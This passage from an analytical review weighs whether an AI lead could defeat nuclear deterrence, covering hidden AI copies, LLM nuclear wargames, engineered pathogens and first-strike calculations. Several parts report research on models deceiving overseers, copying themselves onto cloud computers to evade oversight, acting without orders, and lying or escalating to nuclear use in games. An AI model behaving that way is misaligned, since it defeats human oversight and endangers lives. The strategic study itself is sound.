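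A rival that stole the leader's model could quickly use it to defend itself, by searching its own networks for flaws or working out which of its launchers are visible from space. The rival would still lack the leader's satellites and factories, and the leader would soon have a better model. But in the window calculation, theft would shorten both the time the rival takes to notice a threat and the time it takes to respond. An AI lead is therefore less secure than a lead in submarines, as long as the rival has good spies and enough chips.

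A state that leads in AI may have a reason to negotiate while it is ahead, because a lead is hard to keep, but a rival would probably see its proposals as an attempt to preserve its dominance. Hatz's review cites the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, which the Soviet Union rejected as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons came only after both superpowers had become vulnerable to each other.

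### A civilian technology with no clear moment of use

Eighteenth-century clockmakers developed the marine chronometer, which let merchant ships work out their longitude. Warships could use it too, and Pruet and colleagues say that countries once safe from European navies soon became vulnerable to them. AI is more like the chronometer than the warhead, because most people who pay for it want it for ordinary work.

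Private spending on AI is already comparable to military research budgets. Private investment in AI in the United States exceeded $100 billion in 2024, and the largest cloud companies were spending several times that on AI infrastructure in 2025. The Pentagon's budget for research, development and testing in 2025 was about $140 billion. A government can thus acquire a means of speeding up weapons research that its companies' customers have largely paid for. A rival therefore cannot infer much about military plans from the size of a new data centre.

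Nuclear deterrence also benefits from a clear boundary. Everyone would recognise a nuclear explosion, and a state can threaten to retaliate if one happens on its territory. People use AI constantly, so a state cannot credibly threaten to respond whenever a rival uses it. Supporters of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) have the same difficulty defining which AI research would cross a red line.

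A threatened state can still deter an AI leader from invading or attacking its missiles by promising to retaliate, whether people or AI planned the attack, but it cannot easily deter the leader's preparations for one. If the leader's analysts used a new model to search ten years of satellite images and found most of the threatened state's launchers, that state's position would be much worse, even though the analysts had done nothing that looked like an attack.

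### When the leader does not control its own AI

Nuclear weapons can explode by accident or fall into the wrong hands, but they have no aims of their own, so they do not try to get around their safeguards. Engineers protect them with permissive action links, coded locks that prevent unauthorised use. Hatz mentions a proposal for similar locks on AI. The Los Alamos paper gives a reason to doubt that they would be enough, citing research in which large models deceived their human overseers and hid their true objectives.

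A state might therefore look like the AI leader without being able to control the systems that give it the lead. Rendall and colleagues regard this as the new danger in an AI race, in addition to the familiar dangers of losing the race or starting a war.

An AI outside human control could draw the leading state into a war. Suppose the AI broke into a rival's early-warning network without orders. The rival would probably assume that the leading state's government had ordered the intrusion, and it might prepare to retaliate against people who knew nothing about it. A denial would be hard to believe because a guilty government would also deny it.

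A leading state's doubts about whether it can control its AI could also protect its rival. The leader would be reluctant to let the AI choose targets for a first strike, and each extra month of testing would shorten the period in which the rival is vulnerable. But if a competitor were close behind, the leader would feel pressure to cut testing short. Restraint is probably strongest when the lead is large enough that the leader doesn't have to hurry, which is also when it has the most time to prepare an attack.

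### AI as its own second strike

If AI becomes powerful enough to threaten nuclear forces, a state might try to retaliate with AI instead. Hatz cites a 2022 paper in which Baum and colleagues suggest that credible threats to retaliate for attacks on AI infrastructure could help rival AI powers coexist. Baum and colleagues were discussing how to protect AI, but a state might also hide copies of a model around the world and instruct them to attack the enemy's power grid, banks and factories if its own government were destroyed.

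The copies would be easy to hide, because a large model can fit on a single drive and a state could store thousands of drives abroad. Running the copies would be harder, because a capable model needs specialised chips and a lot of electricity, and an attacker would target the data centres that provide them. The copies might instead rent or hijack other computers. The Los Alamos paper cites research showing that models have some potential to copy themselves out, set themselves up on cloud computers and evade oversight.

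The copies would then have to do enough damage. Unlike a nuclear warhead, a cyberattack usually depends on finding a flaw in the enemy's software. Suppose a state hid 1,000 copies and the AI leader found 95 percent of them. If the remaining fifty all relied on the same flaw, the leader could stop them with a single repair. The state that most needed this kind of deterrent would have the weaker AI, and would be attacking networks that a stronger AI had already searched for flaws.

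The state would also find it hard to convince its enemy that the threat was real. It can parade its missiles and test them over the ocean, but demonstrating a cyberattack would reveal the flaw that made it possible. Copies of the AI that could act after their government was gone would need to be able to act without permission, so they might attack during a long power cut or change their objective.

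AI retaliation might add to a lagging state's nuclear deterrent by giving the leader another threat to consider, but it would be a poor replacement for that deterrent. The lagging state would probably gain more by using its AI to hide its launchers and repair its communications. The AI leader has less need of a second deterrent, but hidden copies of its AI would be useful for rebuilding after an attack on its data centres.

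### Nuclear crises between AI models

Governments may also consult AI about whether to threaten or use nuclear weapons. In *AI Arms and Influence*, published in February 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, one with better technology and the other with stronger conventional forces. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

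On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it would do, and then secretly chose an action. The announcement could be a lie. Both sides moved at once, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The program occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more violent one without telling its opponent that this was an accident.

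In Payne's games, nuclear threats seldom made the other side back down. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of the 268 nuclear-level actions with an observable response. The figure fell to 18 percent once a model had escalated to using tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. At least one side used them in 95 percent of the games. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

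GPT-5.2 lost every open-ended game against the other models, despite its greater nuclear strength, because they learned that it would not use its weapons. Deadlines made it escalate far more readily, and it won 75 percent of the games that had them. It twice ended up in all-out nuclear war, both times because an accident turned a lesser nuclear action into the most extreme one on the scale.

This is weak evidence about governments. Payne calls the scenarios "deliberately artificial", and they reward winning in a way that real crises do not. The models had no cities, families or allies to lose. There were only 21 games, and the 268 actions within them are not independent, since one aggressive game can supply dozens of them. The 25 percent figure is also a narrow measure of deterrence, because it covers only whether an opponent backed down after a nuclear-level action, which could be an alert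 or demonstration as well as an attack. The games began with a crisis, but deterrence mostly succeeds by preventing one.

No later study repeats the experiment exactly. In the closest one, *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) put AI players in charge of two nuclear states with a border dispute. The players avoided war when they set their own goals, and they avoided it again when League and Dawson gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. This suggests that much of the violence in such games comes from the instructions. However, League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and let the players write their own moves instead of choosing from a list, so they cannot say which difference from Payne's design mattered.

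A much larger test points to the same instability. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models single questions about nuclear policy and collected about 380,000 answers. In escalation scenarios, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 percent of answers, depending on the model. When the researchers asked the same question five times, all five answers matched for only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea.

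Seven of the nine nuclear states have said in some form that people will keep control over nuclear use, but a model could still influence which options those people see. Matlin (2026) argues in *Position* that wargames run with language models should not shape any government's plans or crisis decisions without a safety case that outsiders can audit. Matlin thinks the best use of such games for now is to find out how the models fail.

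One experiment comes closer to the situation of an AI leader whose rival has lost its second strike. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise the only nuclear power in a two-country contest, whose rival could not retaliate. GPT-5.2 launched in every English run, even when its side was winning. Claude Opus 4.6 launched in 90 percent of English runs when its side was losing, but never when its side was level or ahead. When its side was winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of English runs and in no Japanese runs.

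The prompt presented the contest as a game that the models' leaders expected to win, and it did not mention civilians. The result changes with the language of the question, so it is not a reliable forecast of what a government would do.

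## Engineered pathogens as a weapon and as a deterrent

A state that expected to lose its nuclear second strike might look for another way to retaliate. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* lists an engineered pathogen among such a state's desperate options. Goldstein and Salib also mention biological weapons, but as something a country with AGI might develop for its own use. Terrorist groups might want them too, and better AI could enable more people to obtain them.

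An AI leader attacking a rival with an engineered pathogen would want to escape blame, while a weaker state threatening to retaliate with one would have to convince its enemy that the weapon existed and worked. A group intent on mass killing might not care whether anyone identified or punished it.

### How pathogens compare with nuclear weapons

In favourable conditions, a biological weapon might kill as many people as a nuclear one. *Pathogens as Weapons* (Koblentz, 2004) accepts this but argues that killing power alone does not make a weapon a good deterrent. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a Harvard report on AI and biological risk, also warns against treating biological weapons as a variant of nuclear ones. The table lists the main differences.

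| | Nuclear missile | Engineered pathogen |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Early-warning systems detect and track the missile | Investigators may need years, and may fail |
| Delay | About half an hour between continents | Days or longer before victims fall ill |
| Control of spread | The attacker chooses the target, though fallout can drift | A contagious disease can reach the attacker's own people |
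| Defences | Interceptors might stop some missiles, but nothing protects a city from the explosion | Vaccines, drugs, masks and filtered air can reduce the harm |
| Secrecy | States display and test their missiles | States hide their programmes, which a treaty bans |
| Ease of acquisition | Builders need enriched uranium or plutonium, and typically about ten years | Builders can use equipment that ordinary laboratories also need |

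Biological weapons have spread less than their ease of acquisition would suggest. In 1993 a US congressional agency estimated that more than 100 states could develop them. Yet Cross and Carus, in *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon*, count only about two dozen countries with organised programmes since 1900. Most programmes had fewer than 100 staff and never produced an effective weapon. Cross and Carus conclude that governments mostly saw little use for such weapons.

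### An attack that nobody can trace

A pathogen would be a poor way for a state leading in AI to disarm a nuclear rival. It would take days or longer to make people ill, so a government that realised what was happening could retaliate while it still functioned. It would also not reach submarine crews already on patrol. The disease might spread to the attacker's own population. Goldstein and Salib imagine "genetically targeted" weapons, which might avoid that problem. However, Sherwood-Randall and colleagues consider targeting an ethnic group extremely challenging at present, partly because hostile neighbours are often genetically similar.

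Engineered pathogens would appeal to the leader mainly because it could deny using them. INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, warns that uncertainty about who carried out an attack makes it harder to respond proportionately and favours attacks short of open biological warfare. The leader could use such attacks, like the small, deniable cyberattacks described earlier, to weaken a rival without giving it a clear reason to retaliate.

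A simple calculation shows how much doubt about the attacker's identity weakens deterrence by punishment. The punishment an attacker should expect is

E = a × r × D,

where a is the chance that the victim identifies the attacker, r the chance that the victim then retaliates, and D the damage the retaliation would do. Suppose a is 30 percent, r is 50 percent and D is 1,000 units. The expected punishment is 150. For an unmistakable missile attack that is certain to bring retaliation, it is about 1,000. An attacker hoping to gain 200 would therefore be deterred from using a missile but not from using a pathogen.

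Doubling the chance of identification to 60 percent would raise the expected punishment to 300, enough to deter this attacker. In practice, the two probabilities are linked, because a government that was only 60 percent sure who had attacked it would probably hesitate to kill millions of people in response, and its allies might refuse to help.

Investigations have been so slow that a leader considering a biological attack may expect to leave office before anyone identifies the source. Outsiders took almost twenty years to establish that a 1979 outbreak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk came from an accident at a weapons plant. The FBI took about seven years to name a suspect in the 2001 letter attacks in the United States, and the origin of COVID-19 is still in dispute. The United Nations has a procedure for investigating alleged biological attacks, but according to Sherwood-Randall and colleagues,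 nobody has ever used it for that purpose.

AI could help investigators trace an engineered pathogen to the laboratory that made it, because laboratories have habits in how they engineer DNA that software can learn to recognise. In a 2020 competition, a machine-learning system identified the correct laboratory for 81.9 percent of engineered DNA samples. But such a system can recognise only laboratories in its training data, and most laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens are missing from the public collections. If the data covered half of the laboratories that might be responsible, the same system would identify the right one about 41 percent of the time. Even a correct match would not show who had ordered the attack, or whether someone had stolen the material.

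A state with a large AI lead would have better forensic tools and might be able to read its rivals' messages, so it could often identify an attacker when a lagging state could not. It could then threaten punishment more credibly than its rivals. But the lead could also make the leader's own attacks easier to attribute, because a pathogen far beyond anyone else's science would point to the leader. The leader could avoid this by using a less advanced pathogen, though it would then give up part of its technical advantage.

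Mistaken attribution is dangerous too. Koblentz warns of "catalytic war", in which a third party stages an attack to make two other states fight each other. Even a natural outbreak might have this effect. If a new disease appeared in a lagging state during a nuclear crisis, its government might believe that the AI leader had begun to attack, and scientists would probably be unable to establish the disease's origin in time.

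### A deterrent that must be both known and secret

A weaker state that wanted to use a pathogen as a deterrent would have the opposite problem, because the threat works only if the enemy believes it. Furmanski (2015) points out that Hiroshima, Nagasaki and later open-air tests made the power of nuclear weapons obvious. The superpowers could display their missiles because doing so did little to help the other side stop them.

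If a state revealed its biological weapons, its enemy could stockpile treatments, vaccinate people at risk and watch for the first cases. The state would also admit that it had broken the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans developing, producing and possessing such weapons. Cross and Carus report that only the United States and Egypt have ever disclosed a biological weapons capability while they still had one.

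North Korea and Iraq each tried to rely on secret chemical and biological weapons as a deterrent, but failed to deter anyone with them. North Korea behaved aggressively in the late 1960s, reportedly because it believed its new weapons would discourage a strong American response. The United States did not know about the weapons and responded forcefully. During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq hid missiles with chemical and biological warheads, and the missile commanders had orders to fire if a nuclear weapon hit Baghdad or if they lost contact with the leadership. Israel and the United States did not learn of this until Iraqi officials revealed it in 1995.

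A state could hint at a weapon without describing it. The hint would give an enemy less information for preparing defenses, but the enemy could more easily dismiss it as a bluff. To be convincing, the state might have to let foreign spies find some evidence, and it could not be sure they would find only what it intended.

### Martin and Koblentz on biological deterrence

The political scientist Susan Martin argued in 2002 that biological weapons could deter attacks on a state's vital interests. Because they are easier to acquire than nuclear weapons, even small states could use them to keep major powers from intervening. She predicted a "biological revolution" in world politics comparable to the nuclear one. She accepted that the effects of a biological attack are less certain than those of a nuclear one, but argued that even a small chance of disaster should be enough to deter.

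Koblentz replied that deterrence between nuclear states rests on an assured ability to retaliate, which biological weapons cannot provide. Weather and other conditions make their effects hard to predict, and no state can test them realistically without experimenting on large numbers of people. A surprise attacker can wait for favourable conditions, but a state that has just suffered a first strike may be unable to choose when or where to retaliate, and its enemy would be most alert then. Koblentz allowed that biological weapons might deter others from using similar weapons, or add a little to a state's overall deterrent.

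In the earlier example of a contest between nuclear states, an AI leader would gain 10 units by forcing a change of government in a rival state. If the rival's biological retaliation has a 10 percent chance of working and would do 1,000 units of harm, the leader's expected loss is 100, far more than its gain, which supports Martin's argument. But if vaccines and other defences would cut the harm by 95 percent, the expected loss falls to 5, less than the gain, and the threat no longer deters.

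Martin's argument is therefore strongest against a cautious opponent with poor defences. Koblentz's is more convincing when the opponent leads in AI, because that state could develop countermeasures quickly and its skill at hacking and analysing intelligence would make secrets harder to keep.

The debate resurfaced in 2015, when Seth Baum suggested replacing some nuclear weapons with non-contagious biological weapons, because these could not cause a nuclear winter or a pandemic. Koblentz objected in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (*The myth of biological weapons as the poor man's atomic bomb*, 2015) that secrecy protects a deterrent force poorly, because a single defector can expose the whole programme and the state may not find out how much the enemy has learned.

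### The American renunciation and the Soviet programme

In November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons. The government said the weapons had unpredictable effects and little military use. Koblentz writes that officials also worried about other countries acquiring such powerful and accessible weapons. The United States already had nuclear weapons to deter its enemies and gained little from adding biological ones.

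Soon after the American announcement, the Soviet Union instead decided to greatly expand its own programme, and it continued the work after the Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975. The programme lasted more than sixty years and employed tens of thousands of people. The Soviet government classified it even more strictly than its nuclear weapons. American intelligence badly underestimated its scale, so the programme could add little to Soviet deterrence.

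Western governments learned much more when a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Another, Ken Alibek, reached the United States in 1992. The convention has no inspection system, so it had given other states no way to check compliance. Talks on a protocol to strengthen it stopped in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. American officials said the protocol would not catch secret weapons work and would expose too many commercial and military secrets.

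Secrecy also weakened the Soviet leadership's control. In May 1990 Mikhail Gorbachev secretly ordered a halt to much of the programme. General Yury Kalinin, who ran the supposedly civilian organisation behind it, inserted a loophole that let the funding continue and then withheld the order from the heads of his institutes. A government that cannot stop its own programme would also have trouble convincing an enemy that the programme had ended.

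Historians disagree about how many biological weapons programmes there have been. Koblentz cites official US figures in which the number of states suspected of developing biological weapons rose from four in 1972 to thirteen about thirty years later. Cross and Carus find that the number of active offensive programmes peaked in the late 1970s at no more than ten. The gap may partly reflect the difference between suspected and confirmed programmes. In April 2025 the US State Department said that Russia and North Korea had offensive programmes and raised concerns about Iran and China.

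Cross and Carus take the small number of programmes as evidence that new technology will not start a biological arms race. This is good evidence about the past, but it comes largely from a period when the major powers could rely on nuclear deterrence. The United States, Britain and France gave up biological weapons and kept nuclear ones. If an AI leader could destroy or intercept a rival's nuclear weapons, the rival would lose the deterrent that had made biological weapons seem unnecessary. A desperate government might then try to develop them, though it would still have to overcome the problems Koblentz describes.

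### A vaccine held by one side

Two states that could each infect the other with the same disease would both be vulnerable. If one of them secretly developed an effective vaccine and protected its population, it could attack with little fear of the disease spreading back or being used in retaliation, much as a perfect missile defence would protect a state from retaliation with missiles. AI might make such one-sided protection more likely if one state could design vaccines much faster than its rivals.

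But after designing a vaccine, a state still has to vaccinate people. In December 2002, as war with Iraq approached, the United States began a campaign to give an existing smallpox vaccine to nearly a million soldiers, health officials and medical workers because it feared an enemy might use the disease as a weapon. By late 2003 the armed forces had vaccinated more than 500,000 people, but the civilian campaign had reached fewer than 40,000 of its planned 440,000.

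Vaccinating a whole country would take much longer. At three million doses a day, a very fast pace, vaccinating 300 million people would take 100 days. A rival would almost certainly notice, and might conclude that it had 100 days to act. A state could more quietly vaccinate just its leaders and armed forces, but its cities would remain exposed.

The vaccinated state would also have to trust the vaccine. It could not safely release the disease to find out whether the vaccine worked, and the pathogen might change as it spread. Its trading partners and allies would be unprotected unless it warned them, and warning them would reveal the plan to more people. Its rival might also still have nuclear weapons, in which case mutual assured destruction would remain even though the two states were no longer equally vulnerable to the disease.

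A state that builds up its vaccines purely for defense might still alarm its rivals. In 2001 the *New York Times* revealed that American agencies had secretly carried out biological projects that they called defensive. Some of the work looked enough like weapons development to raise doubts about whether the United States respected the Biological Weapons Convention. An AI leader that wanted to reassure others could publish its vaccine designs and help other countries make the doses. This would also protect its own people, since a disease that spreads less abroad is less likely to reach them.

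### A pathogen that spares nobody

A state without a vaccine might threaten to release a disease that would spread everywhere, including among its own people. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* groups engineered pathogens with other "uncontainable symmetric weapons", such as a huge nuclear device that a state could set off at home to poison much of the world. An extreme version of such a weapon, which strategists call a doomsday device, does not need to reach the enemy's capital, because it harms everyone.

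An engineered pathogen would avoid some of the problems of a nuclear second strike. The AI leader could not stop it with missile interceptors, and might not find it by searching for silos or submarines. A small hidden stock would be enough if the disease spread by itself.

Few governments would carry out the threat. A ruler about to lose a border province would not kill most of the population to keep it. The threat becomes believable only when the ruler expects to lose everything, and even then the people asked to carry it out may refuse. The state could hand the decision to a machine, as with automatic nuclear retaliation, but a false alarm could then cause a global catastrophe.

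It would also threaten countries outside the dispute, so neutral states and the weaker state's own allies would have good reason to help the AI leader find and destroy the weapon. COVID-19 caused at least 7 million reported deaths and, by an International Monetary Fund estimate, about $13.8 trillion in lost output through 2024. Cross and Carus think the pandemic has made governments even less willing to release a contagious disease on purpose.

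A pathogen is not a very reliable doomsday device either. The AI leader might isolate its population in time or find a vaccine or treatment, neither of which could protect people from a nuclear winter. The disease could then kill many people in the poorer states with the weakest health systems, including the one that released it, while doing much less harm to its target.

### Groups that cannot be deterred

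Deterrence by punishment depends on the attacker having something it wants to keep. A terrorist group may have no territory, and its members may be willing to die. Koblentz notes that some extremist groups might even welcome retaliation because they want an apocalyptic war. D in the formula above could then be close to zero, or even negative, and better attribution would not deter such groups.

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to spread biological agents about a dozen times in the early 1990s. The attacks failed because the cult used harmless strains by mistake, and the authorities did not learn of the attacks until the trial of the cult's leaders years later. The case shows that a group with the motive can still lack the skill, and that a government may not notice the attempts.

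Researchers disagree about how far AI changes this. In October 2025 Cross and Carus described its effect on less skilled attackers as "untested and unproven". They noted that searches had found no groups that currently wanted to cause a pandemic. By August 2026, Sherwood-Randall and colleagues judged that language models had substantially lowered the barrier of written knowledge, and that laboratory automation was beginning to threaten the barrier of practical skill. These views could both be right, because Cross and Carus's claim is largely about attackers' intent, while Sherwood-Randall and colleagues' is about their capability.

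If more groups could engineer pathogens, states would also find it harder to deter each other, because a government that launched a secret attack could more plausibly blame terrorists. Governments might then rely less on threats and more on preventive strikes. In 1998 the United States fired cruise missiles at a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan because officials believed it was linked to chemical weapons for al-Qaeda, although some in the administration doubted the intelligence. A similar mistake against a nuclear-armed state would be far more dangerous.

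Controls on access to AI models and laboratory services are more useful against such groups than against governments. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues think that screening synthetic DNA orders may stop less sophisticated attackers, but that a state programme could get around it. The United States and China share an interest in these controls, and the Harvard report recommends that the two countries hold talks like earlier ones on nuclear terrorism.

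### Deterrence by denial and its limits

If threats of punishment are weak, a state can try to make an attack fail. Parthemore and Weber (2021), in *A Deterrence by Denial Strategy for Addressing Biological Weapons*, argued for this approach after the COVID-19 pandemic. They feared that hostile governments had watched Washington's failures and might take more interest in biological weapons, but saw promise in technologies that the pandemic had brought into use.

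Such a defence has several layers. Laboratories can look for unfamiliar genetic material in waste water and find an outbreak before hospitals recognise it. Masks and filtered air can protect people before anyone has identified the disease, and vaccines and drugs can follow. These defences do not depend on knowing who attacked, so they work against terrorists as well as states. They are also legal, and a government can advertise them, which gives an attacker less reason to attack if the defences are good.

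In the earlier calculation, the attacker hoped to gain 200 and expected a punishment of 150. Defences that halved the gain to 100 would make the expected punishment larger than the gain, even if attribution did not improve. Early detection is especially effective. If cases double every week, a response that starts four weeks sooner faces a sixteenth as many cases.

Sherwood-Randall and colleagues think that traditional denial is not enough, because determined states will obtain the weapons and some attacks will get through. They propose "deterrence by resilience", which adds the ability to limit the damage and recover quickly. Much of this is still denial in the broader sense used here, because an attack that a country can absorb is less likely to achieve its purpose. Their proposals include a reserve of private laboratories, computers and factories that the government could call on in an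 emergency, modelled on an American scheme in which airlines make aircraft available to the armed forces.

Vaccines are still slow to develop and deploy. When Koblentz was writing, a new vaccine for biological defence typically took eight to ten years. Scientists produced COVID-19 vaccines in less than a year, but by then the virus had spread around the world. AI might shorten the design stage to days, but people would still have to test the vaccine, manufacture it and persuade the public to take it. People cannot wear masks all the time, and after a surprise attack they may not know that they need one. Air filtration in buildings works continuously and against many diseases, but it is expensive.

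The Georgetown Journal of International Affairs' *Deterrence in the Age of Weaponizable Biotechnology* is more pessimistic. It argues that genetically engineered weapons could be so varied and hard to detect that attackers would keep the advantage, and that only unprecedented international cooperation could prevent an arms race. Attackers do have an advantage, because they need only one disease while defenders must prepare for many. But wastewater testing for unknown pathogens, filtered air and good masks reduce it, because they don't require defenders to guess the disease in advance.

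American preparations fall well short of what the technology allows, so the United States could lead in AI and still be slow to detect an outbreak. The 2022 National Biodefense Strategy divided its work among fifteen federal agencies with overlapping authority, according to War on the Rocks. In 2025 the federal government withdrew $11.4 billion from state and local public health, including money for disease monitoring and laboratories. A court ordered it to restore the funds while the case continued, but only for the 23 states that had sued and the District of Columbia. The United States has also left the World Health Organization, so early samples and data from abroad are harder to get.

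A strong biological defence would threaten rivals less than a strong missile defence, because it would leave their nuclear retaliation intact. It would be more threatening to a state if its nuclear weapons no longer worked and a disease was its last threat. Sharing defences with such a state could save many lives there, but its government would have to trust tests and vaccines from the AI leader.

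## What would count as victory

Even if a state that leads in AI could take away a rival's nuclear deterrent, doing so would count as victory only if the state gained something by it. Writers on AI and nuclear weapons use words such as "win" and "dominate" for at least five different outcomes, which require very different capabilities.

| Outcome | What the leader achieves | Must it defeat its rivals' second strike? |
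|---|---|---|
| Disarming a rival unharmed | A splendid first strike with no retaliation | Yes, completely |
| Suffering less than the rival | More of its people and industry survive a nuclear war | Partly |
| Subnuclear dominance | It wins proxy wars and sets the terms of trade, while rivals keep their arsenals | No |
| Lasting control | No rival can resist it or ever catch up | Yes, for every nuclear rival, unless they give in without a fight |
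| Keeping its own security | Nobody conquers it, and it avoids a nuclear war | No |

### Dominance, control and security

Bostrom used "decisive strategic advantage" to mean the ability to create a "singleton", a permanent world government with a single decision-making body. Pimpale found this too vague to test. In his version, a state has a decisive strategic advantage if it can stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while it continues to develop its own, and if it might plausibly choose to do so. Bostrom had treated the will to act separately from the ability, but Pimpale includes it because an advantage that a state would never use would not affect the outcome. A pathogen that killed everyone except a few immune people might give a terrorist group a decisive advantage but would not give a democracy one.

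This definition also allows for victory without a war. Several countries could agree by treaty to build advanced AI together and punish any member that broke away. The leaders of that joint project would then have a decisive strategic advantage.

Other definitions are stricter. *Demonstrating Restraint* requires a state to get its preferred outcomes in every area of power and keep that position indefinitely. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the hope of a "lasting global advantage" and quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* had many readers in the American government. Aschenbrenner wrote that the military advantage "would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents". According to Goldstein and Salib, he imagines superintelligent AI using sensors to find a rival's nuclear weapons and billions of tiny drones to disable them. Dung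 and Hellrigel-Holderbaum caution that very advanced AI might be decisive against a country with today's AI but not against one that was only slightly behind.

People disagree about whether AI would defeat deterrence partly because they define victory differently. Fearon thinks AGI would not let a state seize a large part of a nuclear-armed rival's territory or take over its government. Goldstein and Salib say that the United States would lose much of its power abroad if a rival won the AI race. Both claims can be true, because Fearon's is about lasting control and Goldstein and Salib's is about subnuclear dominance.

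Fearon and Pimpale disagree about the facts, since Pimpale thinks a large AI lead could make a disarming strike possible. But the leading state could meet Pimpale's definition of victory without taking any territory, by forbidding its rival to build advanced AI. Fearon's theory would still apply if the rival saw the ban as a threat to its survival and raised the risk of nuclear war in response. If the rival thought the ban was merely unfair, it might give in.

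Supporters of MAIM consider a stalemate in which nobody builds a superintelligence alone a success, because they want each great power to survive. Someone who wanted the United States to dominate the world would consider it a failure.

### Two cities or twenty

Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that, under the academic theory of mutual assured destruction, destroying 90 percent of Russia's or China's nuclear weapons would mean little, because the remaining 10 percent would still devastate the United States. He added that even one surviving submarine would probably deprive the attacker of "any meaningful notion of victory". Theorists who hold this view also think building forces to hunt an enemy's weapons is dangerous, because it frightens the enemy without making anyone safe.

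Supporters of damage limitation reply that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. This has long been the American government's position, though fewer academics share it. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Winter-Levy, found the argument fairly persuasive. She could imagine a state's leaders seeing their decision very differently if they could destroy 295 of a rival's 300 missiles and face only five.

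The American Physical Society estimates that one warhead over a major city could kill a million people. At that rate, losing two cities would mean about two million deaths, more than the United States has lost in all its wars, and losing twenty would mean about 20 million. A president who was certain that nuclear war was coming would prefer to lose two cities, but one who could still keep the peace would have to compare two million deaths with none. Damage limitation is therefore a much better reason to prepare for a war than to start one. The danger is that in a crisis each government may convince itself that war is coming anyway.

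A state might also gain from damage limitation without fighting. If its rival believes the state would lose only two cities in a nuclear war, the state's threats to escalate become more credible.

Suffering less than the rival is a weaker victory than either side of this debate usually has in mind. If the United States lost twenty cities and destroyed every city in Russia, it would have suffered less than Russia, but it might be much weaker than China, which had stayed out of the war. Nine states have nuclear weapons, so the winner of a war between two of them would still have seven others to deal with.

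### The prize that makes a first strike worthwhile

The first-strike threshold described earlier, from *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* by the finance scholar David Tan, shows how much depends on these judgements. With V as the prize, D as the damage from retaliation, I as the cost of acting and π as the chance of disarming the rival completely, the attacker's expected payoff is

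πV − (1 − π)D − I.

Waiting is worth about zero, so a strike becomes worthwhile when the prize reaches

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π.

Suppose that the attacker would lose 1,000 units of value if twenty of its cities were destroyed, or 50 per city, and that I is 10. In the first row of the table, any retaliation is a total disaster, as in the theory of assured destruction. In the other rows, a failed strike leaves the rival able to destroy only two cities. In the last row, the attacker still wins the prize after losing two cities, so the formula becomes V* = I + (1 − π)D.

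| What happens if the strike fails | V* at π = 0.5 | V* at π = 0.95 | V* at π = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any retaliation counts as losing twenty cities, and the attacker wins nothing | 1,020 | 63 | 20 |
| The attacker loses two cities and wins nothing | 120 | 16 | 11 |
| The attacker loses two cities but still wins the prize | 60 | 15 | 11 |

The argument between the two schools matters most when the attacker is unsure of success. At even odds, an attacker that can accept the loss of two cities will strike for a prize about a seventeenth as large as the other school's threshold. At a 99 percent chance of success, the two schools give thresholds of 20 and 11, and a prize of either size might tempt a government that hoped to dominate the world.

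The threshold rises with D, but not in proportion to it, as Tan says, and it rises much less when the attacker is confident. Doubling D to 2,000 raises the first-row threshold from 1,020 to 2,020 at even odds, but only from 20 to 30 at 99 percent. A lagging state whose launchers are easy to find would therefore gain little from more destructive warheads, and would do better to spend the money on hiding the launchers, which lowers π.

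### Why the race to build AI may lack this restraint

Tan mainly argues that fear of disaster restrains nuclear powers but would not restrain states racing to build AGI. For the race, he redefines some of the letters. V is the value of AGI, π is the chance that it does what its makers intend, and D is the harm to each state from a worldwide catastrophe if it does not. The state that deploys AGI first has an expected payoff of πV − (1 − π)D − I. The state that comes second wins nothing but suffers the same catastrophe, so its expected payoff is −(1 − π)D. Because the catastrophe term is the same in both payoffs, going first is better whenever V is more than I/π, however large D is.

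With the numbers used above and a 50 percent chance that the AI is safe, that threshold is only 20. Suppose AGI is worth 500. A state that deploys it expects to lose 260, but a state that lets its rival go first expects to lose 500. It therefore deploys, although it expects to end up worse off than if nobody had deployed. Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens, here 20 to 1,020, the "suicide region". Doubling the loss from a catastrophe raises the upper limit to 2,020, so a more dangerous technology makes the self-defeating race more likely.

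This result depends on the rival going ahead if the state holds back. If both waited, neither would lose anything. Tan mentions a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which two states can settle on mutual restraint when the risk of disaster outweighs the benefit of being first. Their model covers the choice before a race begins, while Tan assumes the race is already under way.

Tan's model also depends on the assumption that the winner takes everything, including the loser's second-strike capability, so it cannot be evidence that AI would defeat nuclear deterrence. Fearon, Winter-Levy and Lalwani all reject that assumption for a major nuclear power. If they are right, the loser keeps its territory and government, and the two states are racing for a smaller prize than the model assumes.

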